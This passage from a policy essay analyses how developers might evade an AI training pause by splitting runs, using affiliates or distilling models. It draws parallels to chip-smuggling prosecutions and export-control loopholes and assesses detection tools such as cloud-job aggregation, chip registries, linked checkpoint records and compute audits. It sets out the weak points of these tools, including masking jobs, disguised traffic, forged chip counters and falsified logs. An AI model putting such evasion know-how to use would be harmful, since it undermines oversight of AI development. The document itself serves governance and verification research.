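The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a far larger allowance for AI chips. In most countries, a company could have received 26.9 million units of total processing performance each calendar year without an individual licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough to do 10²⁴ FLOP in a week at the speed MIRI's researchers assume.

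An allowance of chips adds up differently from an allowance of compute, because a company still has last year's chips when the new ones arrive. If a company took its full allowance at the start of each year and ran every chip continuously, it would do:

- 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year, with 1,700 chips
- 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the second, with 3,400
- 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the third, with 5,100

The total after three years is about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the threshold in the American state laws. A yearly limit on deliveries therefore lets computing capacity grow indefinitely unless a second rule caps how many chips a company may hold. The MIRI draft avoids this by limiting the size of a cluster, however slowly its owner assembled it.

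A buyer could also have multiplied the allowance by setting up more companies. No one knows whether buyers would have done this, because the allowance never operated. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

### Shell companies and false destinations

A shell company does little or no real business and exists mainly to own things or sign documents. AI chip smugglers have used shell companies to buy hardware in the United States and hide who would receive it.

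The smallest of the main cases concerns Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four defendants owned the company and used it to buy Nvidia chips from a third defendant, a supplier in Alabama. The group allegedly lied about the chips' destination and sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 newer H200s. The defendants received more than $3.89 million from China.

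Those 400 chips have about the capacity of 126 H100s, eight times what the MIRI draft lets anyone run undeclared. At half of peak speed, they could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so even a small smuggling ring could supply enough hardware to break the draft's ban.

FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes the US attorney asking why on earth Janford, a Tampa property company, was sending computer chips to Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain what first alerted investigators. More than a year after the arrests, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the claims in the case as allegations.

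In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came from China, and the government seized over $50 million in chips and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing due in February 2026.

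At $31,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, more than 300 times the MIRI draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. The number that reached a buyer was lower, because some of the chips never left the United States and H200s cost more. Prosecutors charged two other men connected with the scheme. Prosecutors also allege that other participants bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for themselves or for customers in countries where exports needed no licence.

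The largest case involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes sales of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which forwarded $510 million worth to China. The smaller figure is the better guide to what reached China, but some news reports give the whole $2.5 billion as the value of the diversion. For example, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors accused the defendants of conspiring to divert that much.

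The buyer in this case had to get past inspections as well as paperwork. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummy machines because the real ones had already gone to China. They also say that one defendant, the broker Willy Sun, posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm to answer questions during a Commerce Department inspection.

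AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts. He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, the third defendant and a former manager of the company's Taiwan business, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

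In all three cases the alleged conduct is evasion because it depended on lies. Better wording would not have stopped Janford's owners, who were already breaking the rule, but wording does affect how easily a lie works. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which exporters labelled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore, and the paperwork looked valid because neither destination required a licence at the time. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires one for both countries, so a false Malaysian address no longer lets exporters ship without a licence.

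The rule's exemption for companies headquartered in the United States could give smugglers a new reason to set up American shell companies. Janford was a Florida company whose owners both lived in the United States, so a company like it might qualify on paper. The required reports would at least give investigators a record of deliveries to check, but somebody would still have to visit to see whether the chips were there and working.

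### What prosecutions can tell us about the rest

Dennis adds up four cases and gets about $974 million, but the total combines servers that reached China in the Super Micro case, attempted exports in the Houston case, and payments rather than hardware in the Tampa case. In the fourth case, Greg Lui is accused of sending $300 million of servers to China through the company Earthmade Computer. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reported his arrest in October.

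Even a precise total would cover only the smuggling that investigators found. If they found half of it by value, the true figure would be about $1.9 billion, and if they found a tenth, about $9.7 billion. We can't tell from the prosecutions which is closer. A rise in cases wouldn't help us tell either, because it could result from more smuggling or from more agents looking for it.

The cases investigators find probably also differ from those they miss. A property company that exports supercomputers stands out, but a real electronics distributor that diverts one shipment in twenty might never be noticed. Prosecutions also leave out conduct that may be legal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some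 had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

One way to estimate hidden cases is to compare two lists that investigators compiled independently. Suppose American investigators know of 20 smuggling routes, Taiwanese investigators know of 15, and five appear on both lists. The Americans have found a third of the Taiwanese routes. If they have found a third of all routes, the total is:

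20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Taiwan has started to bring its own cases. In August 2026, prosecutors there indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Comparing the smuggling routes found in Taiwanese and US cases could help estimate how many routes exist in total, but there are too few cases for a reliable result. The two governments may also share tips, which would put more routes on both lists and make the estimate too low.

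Prosecutions are more informative about timing, since court papers give dates.

| Case | When the alleged scheme began | When arrests, charges or pleas followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months |
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 months |
| Super Micro | Around October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 | October 2026 | At least 33 months |

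Investigators may have known about a scheme long before they arrested anyone, and they stopped some shipments. Still, three of the four gaps are longer than two years, which is long enough for even an undeclared cluster to reach the MIRI draft's ban. The 5,000 chips in the Houston example could reach it in two or three days. Penalties this late might deter the next developer, but they would not prevent the model from being trained.

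### Restrictions that follow ownership

A company on the Entity List, the American blacklist, can also avoid restrictions without lying by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS traditionally treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different company, so it had to list each one by name. A listed company could set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could add them.

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule counted ownership cumulatively, so if three listed companies owned 20%, 20% and 15% of a fourth, their combined 55% stake brought the fourth company under the same restrictions.

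Owners can also structure their holdings to stay below a fixed percentage. The same three owners could sell a 6% stake to a friendly investor, leaving them with 49%, and keep control through board seats or contracts. The American state AI laws define an affiliate by control, which handles this better in principle. But a supplier can look up shareholdings much more easily than it can find out who really makes a company's decisions.

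The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. That was too short a time to learn whether companies would rearrange their ownership in response. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the trade truce between the United States and China. The episode shows that a government can give up an anti-avoidance rule as part of a wider bargain, and members of a pause coalition would face similar pressure.

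The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because BIS already requires a licence to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the company is on the Entity List. The suspended rule would have more effect on other controlled goods and on Entity List companies based outside China.

Neither ownership test would have covered Janford Realtor on the facts alleged, because its owners were two individuals living in the United States and no listed company held shares in it. Ownership rules work against corporate groups that want to stay lawful, but a smuggler can avoid them by recruiting a buyer with no visible connection. Evasion of a pause would probably divide the same way, with some AI companies moving runs to a subsidiary and other developers paying a stranger to register a run.

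### Small shares of American content

"De minimis" is a legal term for something too small to matter. In export control, a de minimis rule sets how little American material a foreign product must contain for American export law not to apply to it. This matters because, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains, a company has no obligations under the regulations if neither its product nor its activity falls within them.

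The calculation, under 15 CFR 734.4, is a simple share:

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign product

The de minimis limit on controlled American content is 25% for most destinations and 10% for embargoed countries, according to Shipping Solutions, an export-software company. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, companies count only the American parts that would need a licence to reach the final destination, so the same machine can have a different controlled share depending on where it is going.

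Suppose a foreign company builds a $100,000 machine with $30,000 of controlled American parts. The American share is 30%, which is above the 25% threshold, so the machine needs a licence wherever American law would require one. The company could lower the share to 24% in two ways. It could replace $6,000 of the American parts with Japanese ones, or it could keep every American part and add $25,000 of foreign equipment, which would raise the machine's total value to $125,000.

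The second method works because the limit on American content is a share of the total value, so it rises with the total. The EU's one-third test for modified models is also relative. A fixed limit on the value of American content would not have this weakness.

For some sensitive goods, BIS sets the de minimis threshold at zero. BIS's *De minimis U.S. content* lists among these goods foreign-made computers above a certain performance level that contain controlled American semiconductors, when they go to certain countries. The November 2026 rule on data centres also has no de minimis level, as Morrison Foerster point out. If an exporter knows that a foreign-made server with a covered American chip will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies above the rule's threshold, it can't avoid the rule by showing that the chip is a small part of the server's value.

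Even a zero threshold doesn't cover a product with no American parts. After the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei could still design its own chips and have a factory in Taiwan make them. The factory relied on American machines and software, but the finished chips could contain little or no American material, so a test based on content could miss them.

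BIS responded in 2020 by extending a much older provision, the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad can come under American control if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. BIS later wrote a version for advanced computing chips, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps that version's worldwide scope.

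Distillation poses the same problem in AI training. A student model contains none of its teacher's weights, so a rule based on the presence of those weights doesn't cover it, even if it learned most of its skills from the teacher. New York's deleted distillation clause worked like a foreign direct product rule, covering certain models because a larger model had taught them. But the origin of training text is hard to prove, whereas few companies make advanced chip-making machines and a factory can't easily hide which ones it uses.

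The foreign direct product rule also depends on leverage that a pause coalition might lack. Foreign manufacturers obey American law largely because they need American machines, spare parts and software updates. But a developer who has downloaded a teacher model's weights needs nothing more from the company that trained the model.

### The other de minimis rules

Customs officials also use "de minimis" for an exemption that lets people import low-value parcels without paying duty. The United States allowed this for parcels worth up to $800 until President Trump suspended the exemption in August 2025. The exemption was meant to save the cost of collecting tiny sums and had nothing to do with whether the contents were dangerous.

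Parcel rules still have to define a single shipment. The Spanish tax agency's *Single shipment and low value shipment (LVS)* describes a European exemption with a limit of €150. Goods count as one shipment if the same sender dispatches them at the same time to the same recipient under one transport contract, so a seller who sends two €100 parcels on different days has made two shipments, each under the limit. A training limit that applies to each run leaves a similar gap. The gap is tolerable for customs because the treasury loses at most a few euros on each parcel, but under a pause it could let through a banned model.

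US federal regulations (eCFR) also exempt an export from electronic filing if the goods under one commodity code are worth $2,500 or less. An exporter reporting several items under the same code must add their values together first. The MIRI draft also waives reports for small training runs, but it has no instruction to add similar runs together.

### How far the comparison holds

Most tactics for exploiting a training class have a counterpart in export control. The table pairs each counterpart with the response officials or legislators chose.

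| Export practice | Training counterpart | Response in export control |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a large order into low-value orders | Splitting a large run into exempt runs | Ban on splitting and structuring; annual cap for each recipient |
| Ordering through several recipients | Giving each affiliate its own compute allowance | Caps that also count intermediate consignees |
| Buying through an unlisted subsidiary | Training through a subsidiary that stays below the limit | 50% ownership rule, suspended until 10 January 2027; parent-company test for advanced chips |
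| Buying through a shell company with false papers | Registering a run under a false owner or purpose | Prosecution; licences for common transit countries |
| Keeping American content below 25% | Keeping a modification below a third of the original compute | Zero thresholds for sensitive goods |
| Using American technology to make a product without American parts | Distilling a student that contains none of the teacher's weights | Foreign direct product rule |

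The comparison is badly flawed in one respect, which is that models can easily be copied. If agents seize 50 chips at a port, the buyer has 50 fewer chips, but seizing one copy of a model file doesn't affect the others. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on a single drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in under two hours. A checkpoint with everything needed to continue training is about eight times larger and would take most of a day.

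That checkpoint can be sent abroad as a file without going through customs. Chips are shipped in boxes with a declared value and destination, and officials can open them. The Diffusion Rule would have added the weights of some AI models to the list of controlled exports, but BIS removed that category along with the rest of the rule. A law against sending weights abroad would still be hard to enforce, because a file transfer looks much like other encrypted traffic.

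Totals are also harder to calculate for training runs than for exports. Four $5,000 orders always add up to $20,000 of parts, regardless of who placed them or in what order. Training runs should be added together only if they build on one another or the developer combines their results. An export official can apply an annual cap using a list of invoices, but a training inspector would also need a record of which runs went into each model.

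Every sale has at least two parties, which is why there are invoices. The low-value exception binds both the exporter and the recipient, so either can refuse or report a suspicious order, and each keeps records that officials can compare. A developer who rents chips has a supplier in a similar position. A developer who trains on its own 16 H100s has no second party and holds all the records itself.

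In one respect, training is easier to police than smuggling. After the chips arrive, a developer has to run them, often for weeks, so inspectors have longer to find a cluster than customs officers have to find a crate. A cluster of 1,600 H100s draws more than two megawatts with its servers and cooling, and it needs a building, a power supply and staff throughout. This advantage largely disappears for small clusters, because sixteen H100s use about 22 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses.

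## Could a regulator detect splitting?

A cluster of sixteen chips is hard to find from outside. But many developers rent their chips, and cloud providers keep records of who used how many and for how long. A regulator could use these records to look for undeclared training and to work out whether several small jobs, each lawful and openly run, were really one large one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly divides an auditor's work into checking that a company uses its visible computing as it claims and checking that it has none hidden elsewhere.

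### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist designed a detection method around the data that cloud providers hold. It covers three types of structuring:

- **Sequential:** a developer trains a model in a chain of consecutive jobs.
- **Disaggregated:** several cloud accounts train the same model at the same time.
- **Masking:** a developer makes a training job look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a chatbot answering its users.

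A provider knows what hardware a customer ordered and for how long, because it has to reserve the machines. To keep them running, it also records network traffic, data entering and leaving the cluster, and electricity use. Some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't collect the customer's code or training data, which would violate the customer's privacy. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build hardware checks that could confirm such details without revealing them.

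The method first sorts jobs by comparing three measurements with preset thresholds: the job's total compute, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines (how fast they can exchange data).

| Measurements at or above their thresholds | Label |
|---|---|
| All three, or the customer declares the job as training | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
| None | Not training |

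For each customer, the method then adds up the compute of all jobs that are or might be training and that ran one after another. It includes jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. An inspector investigates the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs ran fast enough to reach it within about three years.

Because a chain consists of small jobs, the sorting threshold for compute has to be far below the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴. They don't give a figure for the speed limit, but it follows from the three years:

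10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

About 1,070 H100s would reach that speed, at the efficiency MIRI's researchers assume.

Suppose a customer rents 12,000 H100s and trains a model in six consecutive jobs of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, all well below 10²⁶.

| Job | Ends on day | Running total (FLOP) | Total reaches 10²⁶? | Speed above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, 11 times |
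| 2 | 35 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 53 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 4 | 70 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 5 | 88 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 6 | 105 | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The running total catches this customer only during the last job, when the model is nearly finished. It would catch the customer sooner if the jobs had been booked in advance, since the method also counts jobs waiting to run. The speed test catches the customer during the first job. Splitting the work doesn't avoid this, because six short jobs on 12,000 chips run just as fast as one long job.

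To pass the speed test, the customer would have to use fewer than about 1,070 chips and wait more than three years. Seferis and Fist count a delay that long as a success, although the delay would matter less during a pause.

Masking doesn't help a developer much either. Adding fake activity to a job can only raise the three measurements, so the job still counts as at least potentially training. But a real weather simulation on the same hardware gets the same label, and an inspector may visit its owner.

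### Where the method is weak

Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through scenarios. They did not try it on real workloads, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. So nobody knows how often the method would flag innocent customers.

They accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training, so inspectors would have few customers to check. This approach works for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but not for a strict pause. If the legal threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft's ban, the same three-year calculation would put the speed limit at about eleven H100s, fewer than the sixteen the draft lets anyone run undeclared.

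With so many customers, even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers run small jobs and ten of them are splitting a large run. A test that catches all ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would give inspectors about 510 names, about 500 of them innocent.

The method also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that they will report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist consider this technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, China and the EU would have to cooperate. Erben and colleagues add that a provider's data is less useful as a check when the provider and the AI developer are closely integrated or the same company. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres.

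A regulator can't simply rely on the chips' own records instead. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even high-end chips such as the H100 have no sealed log of their use, and whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chips' counters.

The method keeps a separate total for each customer, so it depends on customers identifying themselves honestly. Banks call their identity checks "know your customer". Cloud providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Erben and colleagues suggest that they could also record a customer's corporate structure, its ultimate owners and why it is renting the chips. President Biden's revoked order required American providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The EU could not run a complete scheme alone, because about 75% of data centres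 are outside Europe.

In the earlier example, Alder, Birch, Cedar and a contractor put 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP into one model, but none used more than 4 × 10²⁵. A regulator that totaled each developer's compute separately would miss this. The speed test still works if the four train one after another, because each has to stay below about 1,070 chips to avoid an inspection, so the chain takes as long as it would for a single developer under the same limit.

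Separate identities are more useful for training done at the same time, because each identity has its own speed allowance. Thirty companies could use about 32,000 chips between them without any exceeding its allowance. A regulator would then have to find out from ownership records, or from the data the companies exchange, that they belong together. Erben and colleagues likewise warn that a sufficiently motivated developer might escape oversight by splitting its work across several cloud providers.

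**Parts that train independently.** The method adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange a lot of data. A customer could train thirty experts separately, each on 1,000 H100s, and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days without either test counting the jobs together. Seferis and Fist say their method fails only for such near-independent training, which is still unproven for frontier models. A regulator could close the gap by adding up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not they communicate, but this would also flag companies that train many unrelated models at once.

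Seferis and Fist expect most training across several sites to remain visible in network traffic. They think a frontier run that exchanged a thousandth of the usual data would still produce a lot of traffic at regular intervals, and that a training job normally has no reason to send any data outside the data centre.

Rahman is much more doubtful. An ordinary home internet connection could carry the traffic of one small site if the updates are compressed. Encryption hides the traffic's content, and a determined developer could disguise its pattern. Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring by internet providers as very low against both private developers and states, although more research might change that.

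The two papers disagree partly because they consider different observers. A cloud provider can see that a stream of data comes from a cluster running at full power, which is suspicious in itself, while an internet provider sees only another busy connection. The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for rented chips than for chips a developer owns and keeps in an ordinary building.

The method is almost useless for detecting distillation. The earlier plan to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a larger model's solutions used only 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and its speed and network traffic would not show where the training text came from.

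### Evidence from chips, money and people

A regulator that can't rely on cloud data has other places to look, though each suits some tactics better than others.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and cluster limits | Hidden clusters; networks of small sites | Chains of runs on registered or exempt chips; distillation |
| Inspections | Undeclared hardware; false descriptions of a run | Work that is lawful at each site |
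| Financial records | Large purchases; one payer behind several companies | Projects that cost little |
| Whistleblowers | The plan behind a set of runs | Small, loyal teams; secret state projects |
| The model's test scores | More ability than the declared compute explains | Whether the cause was a chain, a teacher model or a better algorithm |

**Chip registries and cluster limits.** A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Rahman considers it a strong check on training across many sites, because such training is inefficient and needs more chips than training in a single data centre would. If the registry covers most of the world's chips, a developer will struggle to find enough unregistered ones.

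The registry would be more reliable if regulators could verify where chips are. In one proposal, servers at known places send a chip a coded question and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. In another proposal, a chip stops working unless the authorities periodically renew its licence. But most existing chips can't do either, and a developer can mix old, untracked chips with new ones in the same run.

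The memory limit that MIRI added to its draft addresses a related weakness. Fifty older A100 chips have about the same computing capacity as 16 H100s, but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. Nobody would have had to declare them under a limit on computing capacity alone. Rahman estimates that the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits on one undeclared site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer who wants a larger model has to split it across sites, which makes training less efficient.

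None of this affects a developer who does a hundred exempt runs in a row on 16 H100s. That cluster is within both limits, and a registry would show only that the chips are where their owner said they were.

**Inspections.** The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year under their nuclear agreement from 2011 to 2022, according to Rahman. One visit to a small site could produce evidence that leads to the rest of a network, but Rahman warns that a regulator might find a site and still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. Newer training methods also keep working if a site is lost, so inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time.

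**Financial records.** The hardware for a large run spread over small sites would cost millions to billions of dollars, and private companies find it hard to hide purchases of that size. Bank records also show who paid, which helps investigators with affiliates, since four companies that look unrelated may all send their bills to the same parent. Financial records are much less helpful with a cheap project, because buying 16 H100s is an ordinary business purchase.

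**Whistleblowers.** Installing and maintaining hundreds of small sites takes many people, and any of them could report the project. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would apply a similar model to chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend it to unauthorized training. Erben and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already applies the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches.

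Whistleblowers can also supply evidence that machines don't record. An engineer may know that managers planned ten runs as one project and sized each run to avoid having to report it. But one person could manage a chain of runs on a single small cluster, and would be unlikely to report it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against private developers but poorly against states, whose employees a foreign programme can't easily reach.

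**Test scores.** Scaling laws predict a model's ability from its compute, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also estimate compute from ability. If a developer declares 9 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model that performs like others trained with 10²⁴, the declared compute doesn't explain the performance. The developer may have left out earlier runs, used a larger model to train this one, or found a better algorithm. An inspector can't tell which from the scores alone, but can use them to decide which models to ask about. The check works even if the developer used unregistered chips, provided the developer releases the model.

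Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate the compute for each run using two different methods and report both figures. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. This would make a single false figure easier to spot, but it doesn't help against splitting, because a developer can report each small run accurately and the two estimates will agree.

### Records that link one checkpoint to the next

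A regulator can recognise a chain directly only if it knows which checkpoint each run started from. A linked training record could provide this information. When a run ends, software calculates a fingerprint of the final weights, a short code that changes completely if any weight changes. The developer then signs a record containing the fingerprints of the starting and final checkpoints, the training data and code, and the compute used. The starting fingerprint in the next run's record has to match the final fingerprint in an earlier record.

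Here is a chain of three runs, with the fingerprints shortened to two characters:

| Run | Starts from | Ends with | Compute of the run (FLOP) | Total behind the model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random weights | 4A | 9 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | 4A | C7 | 9 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | C7 | 1E | 9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²² |

Every run is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²² FLOP, but the total passes the limit during the second run. This is true whether one company did all three runs or three companies in different countries did one each. If a developer merges several models, the record can list several starting fingerprints, so the system also works for separately trained experts. It covers chains of fine-tunes in the same way.

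A developer could break the chain by changing a few weights before run 2, which would give the checkpoint a new fingerprint. But run 2 would then start from a checkpoint with no recorded origin, and a regulator could treat that as a breach. The developer could not easily pass the checkpoint off as random weights, because software generates random weights from a short starting number that an inspector can use to regenerate them.

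Developers can also lie in the records, for example about how much compute they used. An auditor can check the records by repeating part of the training and comparing the results, allowing for tiny differences between chips. Suppose a developer's checkpoints divide the training into a hundred equal segments, and the developer falsifies ten of them. An auditor who repeats five segments chosen at random has a 42% chance of including a false one, and repeating twenty raises the chance to 90%. But repeating twenty segments takes a fifth as much compute as the original training, which is expensive for a large run.

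Linked records have two serious gaps. They don't cover training on undeclared chips, and they don't show where the training text came from, so a distilled model can have a perfect record that doesn't include its teacher model.

The technology isn't ready for large-scale use. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal for chips that log their own activity, with regular inspections of the logs and tracking of the chips. They think it could be highly effective, but governments, chipmakers and cloud providers around the world would have to work together.

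*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that operators could add to existing hardware, in principle using parts already on sale. Confidential data would stay inside the monitored facility, but the system depends on physical security, with guards and inspectors making sure that the monitoring devices are wired correctly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifiers need evidence about each job, because totals such as a model's training FLOP would not be enough to catch covert development.

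This helps explain why assessments of verification differ so much. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Both assessments can be right, because counting chips and measuring how heavily they are used is much easier than establishing what each job did and which earlier job it continued.

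Allowing some training also makes verification harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that checking whether training stays below a FLOP limit is arguably more demanding than checking that chips only run approved models. If a facility is allowed no training, one unexplained change to a model's weights proves a breach, but if some training is pre-authorized, inspectors have to measure it and find out what training came before it.

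### Auditing a company's own logs

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing how AI companies use all their compute. Their aim is to slow AI development down by limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable, for example to 15%. The proposal dates from November 2026 and has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the time, the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or program responsible.
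2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In an example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The rest covers other research, checks for misuse, idle chips, and customer use that feeds back into training.

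This approach works well against run-splitting because the limit applies to a share of the company's compute rather than to single runs. A hundred small runs use up as much of the allowance as one large run with the same total compute. The limit also covers experiments, synthetic data and reward models, which limits on training runs often leave out.

Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. Executives could still lie, or staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. A company could also use compute outside the audited system, or label capabilities work as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly,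 in documents that carry legal liability, that they do neither.

The 6% estimate therefore assumes that the extra measures are in place and work, that the auditor gets a nearly complete list of the company's chips, and that the categories are clear enough to apply. The last assumption is difficult because, as Dean and Larsen acknowledge, they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. In presenting the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. The figure is best read as a target for a system that companies have not yet built.

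An error of 6% would be tolerable for a slowdown but much too large for a pause. If the 6% is a share of all a company's compute, a company with a 15% limit might be using 21%, which is still far below 64%. But if 6% of the work of a million H100s escaped the audit during a pause, that would be the work of 60,000 chips. They could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training in less than five hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks.

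The logs would also need a small change to reveal a chain of runs. For research jobs, Dean and Larsen would record the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs the job started. They don't list the model for these jobs, as they do for jobs in which a model answers questions. An auditor could probably work out from the code that one run continued another, but adding the starting and final checkpoints to each entry would make this much easier by linking the runs.

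### Finding a run and proving a connection

A hidden run becomes easier to find as it grows. To do 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, a developer needs about 11,700 H100s, which draw about 16 megawatts with their servers and cooling, and the heat may show up on satellite images. If the developer spreads the chips over hundreds of sites, each site is harder to notice, but more people know about the project. An undeclared cluster above the limit is itself a breach, so inspectors who find one don't have to show what the developer was using it for.

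If a developer has declared several runs, the regulator already knows that they took place and that each was lawful. It has to prove how they are related. If inspectors can get the models' weights, they can compare them. Two models that started from different random weights have little in common, so a close match suggests that one descends from the other or that both come from the same earlier checkpoint. But the MIRI draft gives inspectors no right to checkpoints from runs below 10²² FLOP, which are the runs a developer would use for splitting.

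Even proof that one model was trained from another doesn't show that anyone planned to avoid a limit. Students continue training public models, engineers restart runs after a failure, and companies improve last year's model. A developer that finishes a run in March, likes the result and decides to continue in April leaves the same logs as one that planned both runs in January. If the rule adds up all the compute behind a model, records linking the runs are enough. If the rule forbids only deliberate splitting, the regulator needs the January plan or somebody who saw it.

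## Which rules stop splitting without punishing ordinary research?

Since the 1980s, American law has tried to stop people from splitting bank transactions, with mixed results. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A report doesn't stop the transaction, but investigators can use it to look for drug money or unpaid tax. A customer who wants to avoid being reported can deposit $9,500 at a time.

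### Adding up cash

Banks catch some of this splitting by adding transactions together. Under the rule in eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The total includes transactions at all its domestic branches. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day $6,000 in an employer's account. A bank that knows about both deposits has to report $11,000.

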